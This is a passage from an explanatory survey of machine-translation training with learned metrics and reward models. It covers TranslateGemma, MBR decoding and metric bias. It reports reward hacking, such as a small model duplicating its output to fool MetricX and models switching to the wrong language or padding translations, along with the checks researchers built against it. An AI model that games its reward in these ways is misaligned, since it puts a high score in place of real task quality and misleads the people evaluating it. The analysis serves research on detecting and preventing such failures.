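5. Gemini checked the chosen translations for formatting faults.

This produced up to 10,000 examples per language pair, some of them single sentences and others passages of up to 512 tokens. Translating a million sources 128 times would take 128 million translations, but the comparison in the second and third steps reduces the total to about 3.3 million. It also favours sources for which Gemini's usual translation leaves room for improvement, at least as measured by MetricX.

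For languages with fewer resources, the team added human translations from two existing collections. General instructions and answers made up 30% of the training mixture, so that the models wouldn't lose their other skills. The team fine-tuned Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on this mixture.

### Five sources of reward

The fine-tuned models then went through reinforcement learning on the Gemini translations, without the human ones. Each new translation received rewards from five sources.

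| Source | What it rewards or penalises | Where it applies | Human judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | Overall quality | Whole translation | Direct-assessment ratings and professionals' MQM totals |
| AutoMQM | Major and minor errors | Marked words | Professionals' MQM marks |
| ChrF | Sequences of characters shared with a reference | Whole translation | None, because Gemini wrote the references |
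| Naturalness judge | Wording that a native speaker wouldn't use | Marked words | Google's written instructions |
| General reward model | Reasoning, following instructions and multilingual ability | Whole translation | Whatever went into Gemma 3's general training |

The naturalness judge was the same model that the team was about to train, prompted to mark unnatural wording unless the source was equally unnatural. This kind of judge is easy to set up, but it may miss the kinds of unnatural German that the model produces in its own translations.

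MetricX gives good translations low scores, so the team subtracted its score from 5 to make a reward. The reward ranges from −20 for the worst possible translation to 5 for a perfect one. They doubled the ChrF score to put it on roughly the same scale as the other rewards.

### Adding the rewards word by word

A reward for a whole translation applies equally to every word, as in the earlier experiments with users' scores. *PAMT* (2026) describes a standard training method in which the reward arrives only at the last token. Each token's return is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end, so every token gets the same return.

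TranslateGemma adds the penalties for marked errors to this shared number. The training signal for the token in position *t* is:

*A*ₜ = (*s* + *e*ₜ − *m*) / *d*

Here *s* is the reward for the whole translation, and *e*ₜ is the penalty at that token, which is 0 if no error is marked there. The averages *m* and spreads *d* of these sums across the batch put the signals on a common scale. Training makes the token more probable if its signal is positive and less probable if it is negative.

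Suppose the batch contains only two translations of the leaflet's storage advice. The first is "Keep the tablets in the freezer and away from children". MetricX scores it 4, so its reward is 1, and AutoMQM marks "freezer" as a major error (−5). The second is "Keep the tablets in the fridge and away from kids". MetricX scores it 1, so its reward is 4, and AutoMQM marks "kids" as a minor error (−1). The table treats each word as one token and ignores the other three sources of reward.

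| Words | Sentence reward | Penalty | Sum | Signal | Signal from the sentence reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "freezer" | 1 | −5 | −4 | −3.08 | −1 |
| The other nine words of that translation | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.60 | −1 |
| "kids" | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0.40 | 1 |
| The other nine words of that translation | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.89 | 1 |

With the sentence reward alone, training would discourage "children" as strongly as "freezer". With the marks added, training discourages "children" only slightly, and much less than "freezer". It still encourages "kids", because that word occurs in the better translation and its penalty is too small to outweigh that.

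A correctly marked error can identify a bad word from one translation instead of many. But if AutoMQM marked "the freezer and away from" instead of "freezer", training would also discourage four correct words.

When a translation leaves something out, there is no wrong word to penalise, so the sentence reward has to penalise the omission. MetricX's training on truncated translations is therefore particularly useful.

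### Where people took part

People contributed directly to TranslateGemma in two ways. Translators wrote the texts used for some low-resource languages in supervised fine-tuning, and professionals marked errors in the finished models' output. The ratings behind MetricX and the marks behind AutoMQM came from earlier years and covered other systems' translations.

Models did the rest of the work. Gemini wrote most of the examples to imitate and all the references for reinforcement learning. MetricX had an unusually large role. Its scores determined which sources were used and which of 128 translations was kept, supplied part of the reward, and helped to measure the result. Any bias in those scores that people don't share could therefore affect the models during data selection and training, and then raise their scores in the evaluation.

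### What the metrics found

The team tested the models on WMT24++, a set of texts for translation from English into 55 languages and regional varieties. Lower MetricX scores are better, and higher COMET-22 scores are better.

| Model | MetricX before | MetricX after | COMET-22 before | COMET-22 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 4.04 | 3.09 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| 12 billion | 4.86 | 3.60 | 81.6 | 83.5 |
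| 4 billion | 6.97 | 5.32 | 77.2 | 80.1 |

MetricX scores improved for all 55 language pairs. The 12-billion-parameter model scored better on average than the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, so it would need much less compute to produce translations of the same quality.

Finkelstein and colleagues consider the COMET-22 scores evidence that the improvement extends beyond the rewards they used. That is reasonable, but COMET-22 and MetricX were both trained on WMT's direct-assessment ratings, so they may reproduce some of the same rater mistakes. The two metrics gave conflicting results on one small test of translating text in photographs. For the 12-billion-parameter model, MetricX improved from 2.33 to 2.08, while COMET-22 worsened from 74.9 to 72.8.

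The report gives no scores for the models after supervised fine-tuning alone and no separate results for each reward, so it doesn't show how much the marked errors helped or whether reinforcement learning produced most of the gain. Much of it could have come from imitating a stronger model's good translations, just as much of the gain in the eBay experiment came from imitating an existing system.

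### What professional translators found

Professional translators evaluated the models by marking errors with MQM in ten language pairs. The texts were news, social media posts and literature from WMT's 2025 test set. To avoid tiring the translators, the team cut each document to at most 12 source sentences and split book chapters into passages of that length. For each document, one translator marked every model's translation.

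The table compares the 27-billion-parameter models before and after training. MetricX scores are available only for translation from English. Lower scores are better on both measures, and the two measures come from different test sets.

| Language pair | MetricX before | MetricX after | Translators' MQM score before | Translators' MQM score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 2.60 | 1.88 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
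| English to German | 1.63 | 1.19 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| English to Marathi | 4.11 | 3.17 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| English to Korean | 3.43 | 2.81 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| English to Swahili | 5.92 | 4.45 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| English to Chinese | 2.47 | 1.86 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| English to Serbian | 3.75 | 2.78 | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | – | – | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Czech to German | – | – | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Japanese to English | – | – | 11.6 | 13.4 |

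The translators found fewer or less serious errors in seven of the ten pairs, which is good evidence that the training improved the translations and not just their automatic scores. Serbian improved most in points and Marathi most in proportion, and MetricX had no MQM data for either language.

TranslateGemma's 12-billion-parameter version did much worse in the human evaluation than on MetricX. The translators gave it more error points than the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in seven language pairs, the same number in one, and fewer only for Italian and Marathi. For Serbian, its MetricX score was slightly better than that of the 27-billion-parameter TranslateGemma (2.68 against 2.78, where lower is better), but the translators gave it 15.8 error points and the larger model 8.7. A developer who relied on average automatic scores could easily choose the wrong model.

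### German and Japanese

For English to German, the MetricX score improved by 27%, about as much as for Italian. The translators' score got worse by 0.1 points, too small a change to mean much. A shortage of human marks probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement, because professionals had marked German translations for the data behind both MetricX and AutoMQM. Gemma 3 was already good at German, so there may have been little left to improve that a translator would notice.

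The difference in test sets could also be responsible. WMT's organisers chose the 2025 texts for their difficulty, and the models may have improved more on the texts in WMT24++. Alternatively, the models may have learned to produce German that MetricX scores higher but people don't find any better. The team could have distinguished these explanations by using MetricX to score the same translations that the professionals marked.

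In Japanese to English, TranslateGemma was clearly worse than the model it started from, with an MQM score 1.8 points higher (higher is worse). Finkelstein and colleagues traced this to mistranslated names of people, places and other entities, and found that other kinds of error had become less common. They could tell this only because MQM sorts errors into categories.

They don't explain why names got worse. One possible reason is that the written form of a Japanese name often doesn't determine its pronunciation. The given name 翔, for example, can be Sho or Kakeru. MetricX and AutoMQM were used without a reference during training, so they may have been unable to distinguish the right reading from a wrong one. ChrF did use a reference, a Gemini translation, but if that had the wrong name, ChrF would have rewarded the model for repeating it. The public MQM data up to 2023 also included no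 translations from Japanese into English, and Juraska and colleagues had dropped most of the 2021 and 2022 direct-assessment ratings of translations into English because the ratings were of poor quality.

Literary passages may have made the problem look worse, because a character's name can appear many times in one passage and each wrong occurrence may count as a major error.

### Pairs chosen by a metric

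TranslateGemma kept only the best of Gemini's 128 translations, but the rejected ones contain information too. Contrastive preference optimisation, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a metric to pick both a good and a bad example. For each source, they took a human reference, a translation by GPT-4 and one by the model they wanted to improve. Learned metrics scored all three without a reference. The highest-scoring version became the preferred one in a preference pair and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, so a machine translation could beat the human one. The training then minimised this loss:

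loss = −log σ(β log π(*y*₁ | *x*) − β log π(*y*₂ | *x*)) − log π(*y*₁ | *x*)

As in direct preference optimisation (DPO), *y*₁ is the preferred translation, *y*₂ is the rejected one, and π is the model during training. The comparison leaves out the starting model's probabilities, so a developer doesn't have to keep a second copy of the model in memory. The last term trains the model to imitate the preferred translation, so it can't satisfy the comparison just by making the rejected one less probable.

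Direct Quality Optimization, a form of DPO that Uhlig and colleagues proposed in 2025, also uses a quality estimation model in place of human preferences.

These methods are simpler than reinforcement learning with five rewards, but a preference pair doesn't show which words made one translation better. If the metric scores the names in a Japanese novel incorrectly, it will label the worse translation as better, and no person checks the pair for mistakes.

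### Do predicted error marks give useful credit?

TranslateGemma uses learned metrics both to choose translations and to train a model. Ramos and colleagues considered both uses in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023). In later work, they argued that a single score for a sentence gives a model too little information to learn from efficiently. They instead used xCOMET to predict error spans and converted the severity of each error into a reward for the words in it. Finkelstein and colleagues cite this later work as an inspiration for their own.

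*PAMT* assigns credit without marked errors. It trains models that reason before they translate, and it rewards each reasoning step that makes the reference translation easier to predict. But it relies on a reference again, which brings back the bias towards one person's wording.

Predicted marks are also more useful for some languages than for others. *Mending the Holes* (2026), which trains the smallest TranslateGemma model further, reports that using xCOMET or MetricX as a reward leads to reward hacking in certain languages. An error detector's reliability could vary just as much between languages. Machine Translate's programme for WMT 2026, which takes place on 28 and 29 October, includes a paper by Zi Chen Koo on whether xCOMET's error spans give useful credit when training a model to translate between Chinese and Malay.

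## Translation models that exploit their automatic judges

A learned metric can accurately score nearly every translation that people have rated and still make a poor reward. Training favours outputs with high scores, so a rare output that the metric wrongly scores highly may become common.

### Rewarding the wrong language

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, used quality estimation models as rewards. In each round of training:

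1. The translation model translates 1,024 sentences, eight times each.
2. The quality estimation model scores the translations, and a program keeps the best one for each sentence.
3. The researchers fine-tune the translation model on the translations they kept.

They ran 10 rounds with the language model LLaMA-2-7B and 20 with NLLB-200-1.3B, a dedicated translation model. The method needs only text in the source language, without reference translations.

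To check whether the translations were improving, they also scored them with BLEURT, a learned metric that uses references and was not part of the reward. They tested each translation model on two groups of languages, one with plenty of training data and one with little. In three of the four combinations, the reward rose while the BLEURT score fell. In two of these, the BLEURT score rose at first, so a developer could have stopped before it fell, but in the third it fell from the start.

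The researchers then looked for bad translations with high rewards. One Chinese heading means "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:". The quality estimation model scored three translations of it as follows.

| English translation | Fault | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:" | None | 2.84 |
| "So trinkt man Red-Label-Whisky:" | In German | 4.58 |
| The correct heading, then five invented rules such as "Never drink alone" | Far too long | 5.60 |

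Such outputs were uncommon early in training. But when the program kept one, the next version of the model trained on it and produced more like it. The error rates could therefore stay low for many rounds and then surge.

He and colleagues therefore added two automatic checks. One rejects any translation that is too long or too short relative to its source, and the other rejects any that a language identification program identifies as being in the wrong language. The table shows the results for NLLB on the languages with less data. COMET is another learned metric that uses reference translations.

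| | Before this training | Reward alone | Reward with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, average of four directions | 71.2 | 73.6 | 79.3 |
| BLEURT, average of four directions | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |
| COMET, Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 | 73.8 | 72.0 |
| BLEURT, Czech to Ukrainian | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 |

Without the checks, many of the translations were in the wrong language, but a developer who looked only at COMET would have concluded that the reward worked. The researchers suspect that COMET did not detect the problem because it resembles the quality estimation model that supplied the reward.

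The checks matter less when training doesn't go wrong. With the same reward and languages, LLaMA-2-7B's average BLEURT score rose from 58.6 to 69.6 without the checks and to 69.5 with them.

Professional translators compared LLaMA-2-7B's translations before and after training with the checks. They judged the new translations at least as good as the old ones for 92.5% of English-to-Chinese texts and 87.3% of Chinese-to-English texts. They didn't see output from a model trained without the checks, so the evidence for the checks themselves comes from automatic scores. The checks catch only crude faults. The mistranslation "Take the tablet on an empty stomach" would pass both because it is in the right language and about the right length.

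### Holes in newer metrics

*Mending the Holes*, published in March 2026, describes similar failures even in better metrics, MetricX and xCOMET, which were trained on both simpler ratings and errors marked by professionals.

The system was supposed to produce a German translation of a French sentence about workers who often need their superiors' approval for decisions and have to obey instructions without question. MetricX predicts penalty points from 0 to 25, and a minor error normally adds 1 point. It gave an Italian translation 0.35, a French paraphrase 0.37, and a German version with added details 0.29, so it rated all three as nearly perfect. Its input includes the source and the translation but not the name of the target language, which helps explain the Italian translation's good score.

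Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, learned to raise its MetricX score by writing its translation twice. MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference, and it reads all the texts it receives as one string. It apparently treated the second copy as a reference, which the first copy matched perfectly. By the end of training, every output had this form, although larger models didn't learn to do this.

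When the researchers trained a larger model, LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, with MetricX as the only reward, the share of its output in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%. They then built a reward with three parts:

- If a language identification program finds the wrong language, the reward is −25, the same as for the worst possible translation.
- Otherwise, the reward starts with MetricX's predicted penalty as a negative number.
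- A word alignment score, multiplied by 20, is added to it.

A program calculates the alignment score by first pairing words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the translation, so additions lower it. Recall is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the source, so omissions lower it. The score is their F1, which is high only if both are high.

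Suppose a source has ten words. A ten-word translation with nine aligned word pairs has a precision and recall of 0.9, so it scores 18 points for alignment. If the model adds ten words of invented detail, precision falls to 0.45 and F1 to 0.6, and the translation scores 12. This 6-point loss is larger than the usual penalty for a major error.

Models can exploit this score in a new way by copying words unchanged from the source, because a copied word aligns perfectly. The researchers therefore use another program to find and mask passages in a foreign language before calculating the score.

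The table compares versions of LLaMAX. spBLEU is a form of BLEU that compares pieces of words. Any output in the wrong language gets the worst possible xCOMET score. The last two columns cover translation from seven languages.

| Reward | Output in the wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX alone | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
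| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| All three parts | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62 | – | – |

The language check alone fixed the most obvious fault, but the translations were still too long. xCOMET scored this version highest, while spBLEU scored it below the original model. The researchers used spBLEU to choose the weight for word alignment because they feared that training had inflated the learned metrics' scores. spBLEU counts shared words, which is a crude way to judge good translations, but it helped here because the reward had not been trained to predict it.

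Word alignment can also have too much influence. When the researchers raised its weight from 20 to 25, spBLEU on their validation texts fell from 19.7 to 16.7. Relying on alignment also risks favouring literal translation. The German idiom *Ich verstehe nur Bahnhof* means "It's all Greek to me", but the nonsensical "I understand only station" would align better.

Native speakers compared translations from the final model and the original for two language pairs. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred the final model's translation 42% of the time and the original's 24%. From English into Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. The rest were ties. This is good evidence of improvement in those pairs, but the automatic evaluation covered 1,414 directions, and a fault that affects only some of them could easily have gone unnoticed.

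### Retraining the reward model

Each of these remedies depends on someone identifying the fault first. Li and colleagues, working on Bilibili's subtitles, used a method that doesn't require this: they retrained the reward model on the translation model's latest output.

A reward model left unchanged couldn't detect the new faults that appeared while the translation model was being trained. Its near-perfect accuracy at the start showed only that it could tell GPT-4o's translations from those of the untrained translation model.

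After each round of reinforcement learning, the researchers had the translation model translate the source texts again. They discarded translations that were very similar to GPT-4o's, added some output from earlier rounds to keep the examples varied, and retrained the reward model to score GPT-4o's versions higher. Then they resumed training the translation model.

| Translation model | GPT-4o's average score | COMETKiwi |
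|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.13 | 64.0 |
| Trained to imitate GPT-4o | 3.46 | 65.9 |
| After round 1 | 3.26 | 65.2 |
| After round 2 | 3.68 | 66.3 |
| After round 3 | 3.53 | 66.5 |

The second round produced a better model than imitation did, but after the third, the model's score from GPT-4o fell while its score from COMETKiwi continued to rise. GPT-4o also wrote the translations that the model was learning to match, so it is not an impartial judge. It gave its own translations an average of 4.00. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the huge number of possible translations, which comparisons alone don't constrain enough.

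They therefore also trained the reward model to predict BLEU scores. On English-to-Chinese texts from WMT, training on comparisons alone lowered BLEU from 33.3 after the first round to 30.1 after the third. With BLEU prediction added, it rose from 34.8 to 39.4. COMETKiwi scores rose in both cases, to 71.9 with comparisons alone and 72.6 with BLEU prediction added.

Retraining always labels the translation model's version as the worse one. As the translation model improves, more of those labels will be wrong, and the reward model will learn to penalise good translations.

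### Choosing the translation that agrees with the rest

A system can also exploit a metric without any further training. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that normally needs a reference, but substitutes the system's own translations for the reference:

1. The system generates many translations of a sentence.
2. A program scores each one against all the others, treating each of them in turn as the reference.
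3. It chooses the translation with the highest average score.

In statistics, "risk" is the expected loss from a choice made under uncertainty. Here, nobody knows the ideal translation, so the program chooses the one that should be closest to it on average, assuming the system's translations are a fair sample of the possibilities.

Suppose a system produces three versions of the leaflet's storage advice, and the metric is the share of words that match in the same position.

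| Candidate | Against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep the tablets in the fridge" | 5/6 and 5/6 | 0.83 |
| "Store the tablets in the fridge" | 5/6 and 4/6 | 0.75 |
| "Keep the tablets in the freezer" | 5/6 and 4/6 | 0.75 |

The program chooses the first, which is correct. But if most of the candidates had used "freezer", it would probably have chosen "freezer", because the metric compares translations only with each other, not with the source.

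Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested the method on translations by Gemini 1.0 Pro. They generated 128 candidates per segment, so choosing each translation took 16,384 comparisons (128 × 128). They also tried best-of-*n* selection with quality estimation models, which needs only 128 scores. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the system picks the most probable word at each step.

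The table gives average scores for 14 language pairs. Lower is better for MetricX, and higher is better for the others. ChrF counts shared sequences of characters.

| Translation chosen by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | BLEURT | ChrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
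| MBR with chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

Each metric's best score went to the translations it had helped to choose. Translations chosen using MetricX also scored well on XCOMET and CometKiwi, but worse than greedy decoding on BLEURT and chrF. If XCOMET and CometKiwi were reliable independent judges, the MetricX translations would be a clear improvement.

Raters marked errors with MQM in 400 segments for each of six language pairs, and the same person marked every version of a segment. In their ratings, translations chosen with a single metric were generally no better than those from greedy decoding. Sometimes they were significantly worse, as with MetricX for Chinese to English and its quality estimation version for English to Malayalam. Kovacs and colleagues call this problem metric bias, because scores from the metric used for selection, and from similar metrics, rise by more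 than the quality does.

In one Chinese story, a customer calls to ask whether an order has been sent, and the seller says not yet, but it can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET both favoured a translation with "they don't have it in stock yet", which invents a reason for the delay. This translation reads more smoothly than the greedy one ("The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon"), but a rater gave it 11 penalty points, compared with 1 for the greedy version.

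Choosing translations with MetricX often made them more fluent but less accurate. In Chinese user reviews, it reduced the penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points per segment but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen this way. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that earlier systems had more to gain in fluency, whereas Gemini's ordinary output was already fluent, so the loss of accuracy outweighed the gain. Only one person rated each segment and only one translation system was tested, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

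### An annual contest with automatic rankings

The WMT 2025 organisers warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that used metrics to choose their outputs. Because that ranking determined which systems people judged, such a system could have taken a place in the human evaluation from one that translated better.

Sharp differences between some automatic and human rankings don't establish metric bias, because ordinary metric errors could also cause them. A better test would be whether systems that used metrics to choose their outputs dropped more places from the automatic ranking to the human ranking than systems that didn't.

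### Several judges, or the same judge several times?

The most successful method in Kovacs and colleagues' human evaluation combined several metrics, including learned metrics and measures of shared words or characters. It ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. Raters found its translations significantly better than those from greedy decoding overall, and it did best in five of the six language pairs. In the story about the seller, CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET-22 gave the invented explanation low scores, so the combined method did not select it.

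Using many metrics takes a lot of computation, but a quality estimation model can first reduce the 128 candidates to 32. MBR decoding then needs 1,024 comparisons per metric instead of 16,384.

Combining metrics helps only if they make different mistakes. Most openly available learned metrics that agree well with people have trained largely on WMT's human ratings, as He and colleagues point out, so they may repeat the same raters' mistakes. Some metrics also belong to the same family and share much of their design.

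The same problem makes it less useful to withhold a metric from training and use it only for the final test. People rated the translations chosen by MetricX's quality estimation version as worse than those from greedy decoding. Yet six other learned metrics, including two versions of XCOMET and three of CometKiwi, gave them better average scores. A developer could easily mistake this for six separate confirmations. BLEURT and COMET-22 gave them lower scores, but in He and colleagues' experiment COMET was the metric that didn't detect the failure. A developer can't tell in advance which withheld metric will detect a new fault.

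According to *Mending the Holes*, Pombal and colleagues found in 2025 that choosing translations with the same metric used to evaluate them, or a related one, can severely distort the metric's scores for individual translations and reduce its agreement with human judgments. These effects are in addition to the few extra points gained by the system that used the metric.

Automatic checks for language and length are more independent because they don't predict anyone's opinion. They also take little enough compute to run on every output. But language identification is unreliable for languages with very little text, and the metrics are often weakest for these languages too.

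Fresh human ratings are the best check, and how many a developer needs depends on the fault. A bilingual reader would notice within minutes that 92% of a model's output is in the wrong language. Using MetricX to choose Chinese user-review translations did much less harm, raising the average from 2.28 to 2.93 error points per segment. A developer who read only a few dozen translations could easily miss that difference. Kovacs and colleagues also suggest having people rate the translations that a metric has chosen and training a new metric on those ratings. They warn that this is slow and costly, and that the new metric might work only for the system whose translations were rated.

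### Two fields with the same problem

Metrics and reward models both predict how people would judge a text, but researchers have mostly studied them separately. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) examined the citations in up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025. Fewer than 10% of those citations were to papers in the other field.

Gehrmann argues that this leads researchers to overlook useful tools. In one test, reward models must pick which of two translations people rated higher, and nobody had tried a translation metric on it. Gehrmann tried COMETKiwi, a metric from 2022 with only 550 million parameters. The table shows accuracy on the difficult examples for COMETKiwi and the two best models from the original test. Guessing would score 50%.

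| | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| COMETKiwi | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

The old metric was best for translation into Chinese and close to the best into German, but much worse into English. So it would be a useful baseline for researchers who build reward models, but not a replacement for the larger models.

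Gehrmann also asked language models whether 7,793 summaries were supported by their source articles. A metric trained on similar human judgements correlated at 0.59 with people's answers, while the best language model reached 0.50. The metric may have done better partly because it had learned the habits of this dataset's annotators. Two models from different companies can also be less independent of each other than two people. The two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same answer 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time.

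He thinks developers of reward models could learn from metrics research to define each quality they score, recruit raters with enough expertise, and check whether the size of a score means anything. Tests of reward models often measure only whether the model picks the better output, so a model can pass even if its scores exaggerate tiny differences. Researchers who use metrics could learn from work on reward models to abandon outdated metrics sooner. He recommends testing new methods from either field on both fields' benchmarks.

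But he advises against merging the fields. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If everyone trained and tested models with the same few metrics, a fault those metrics didn't detect could spread through the models without lowering anyone's score.
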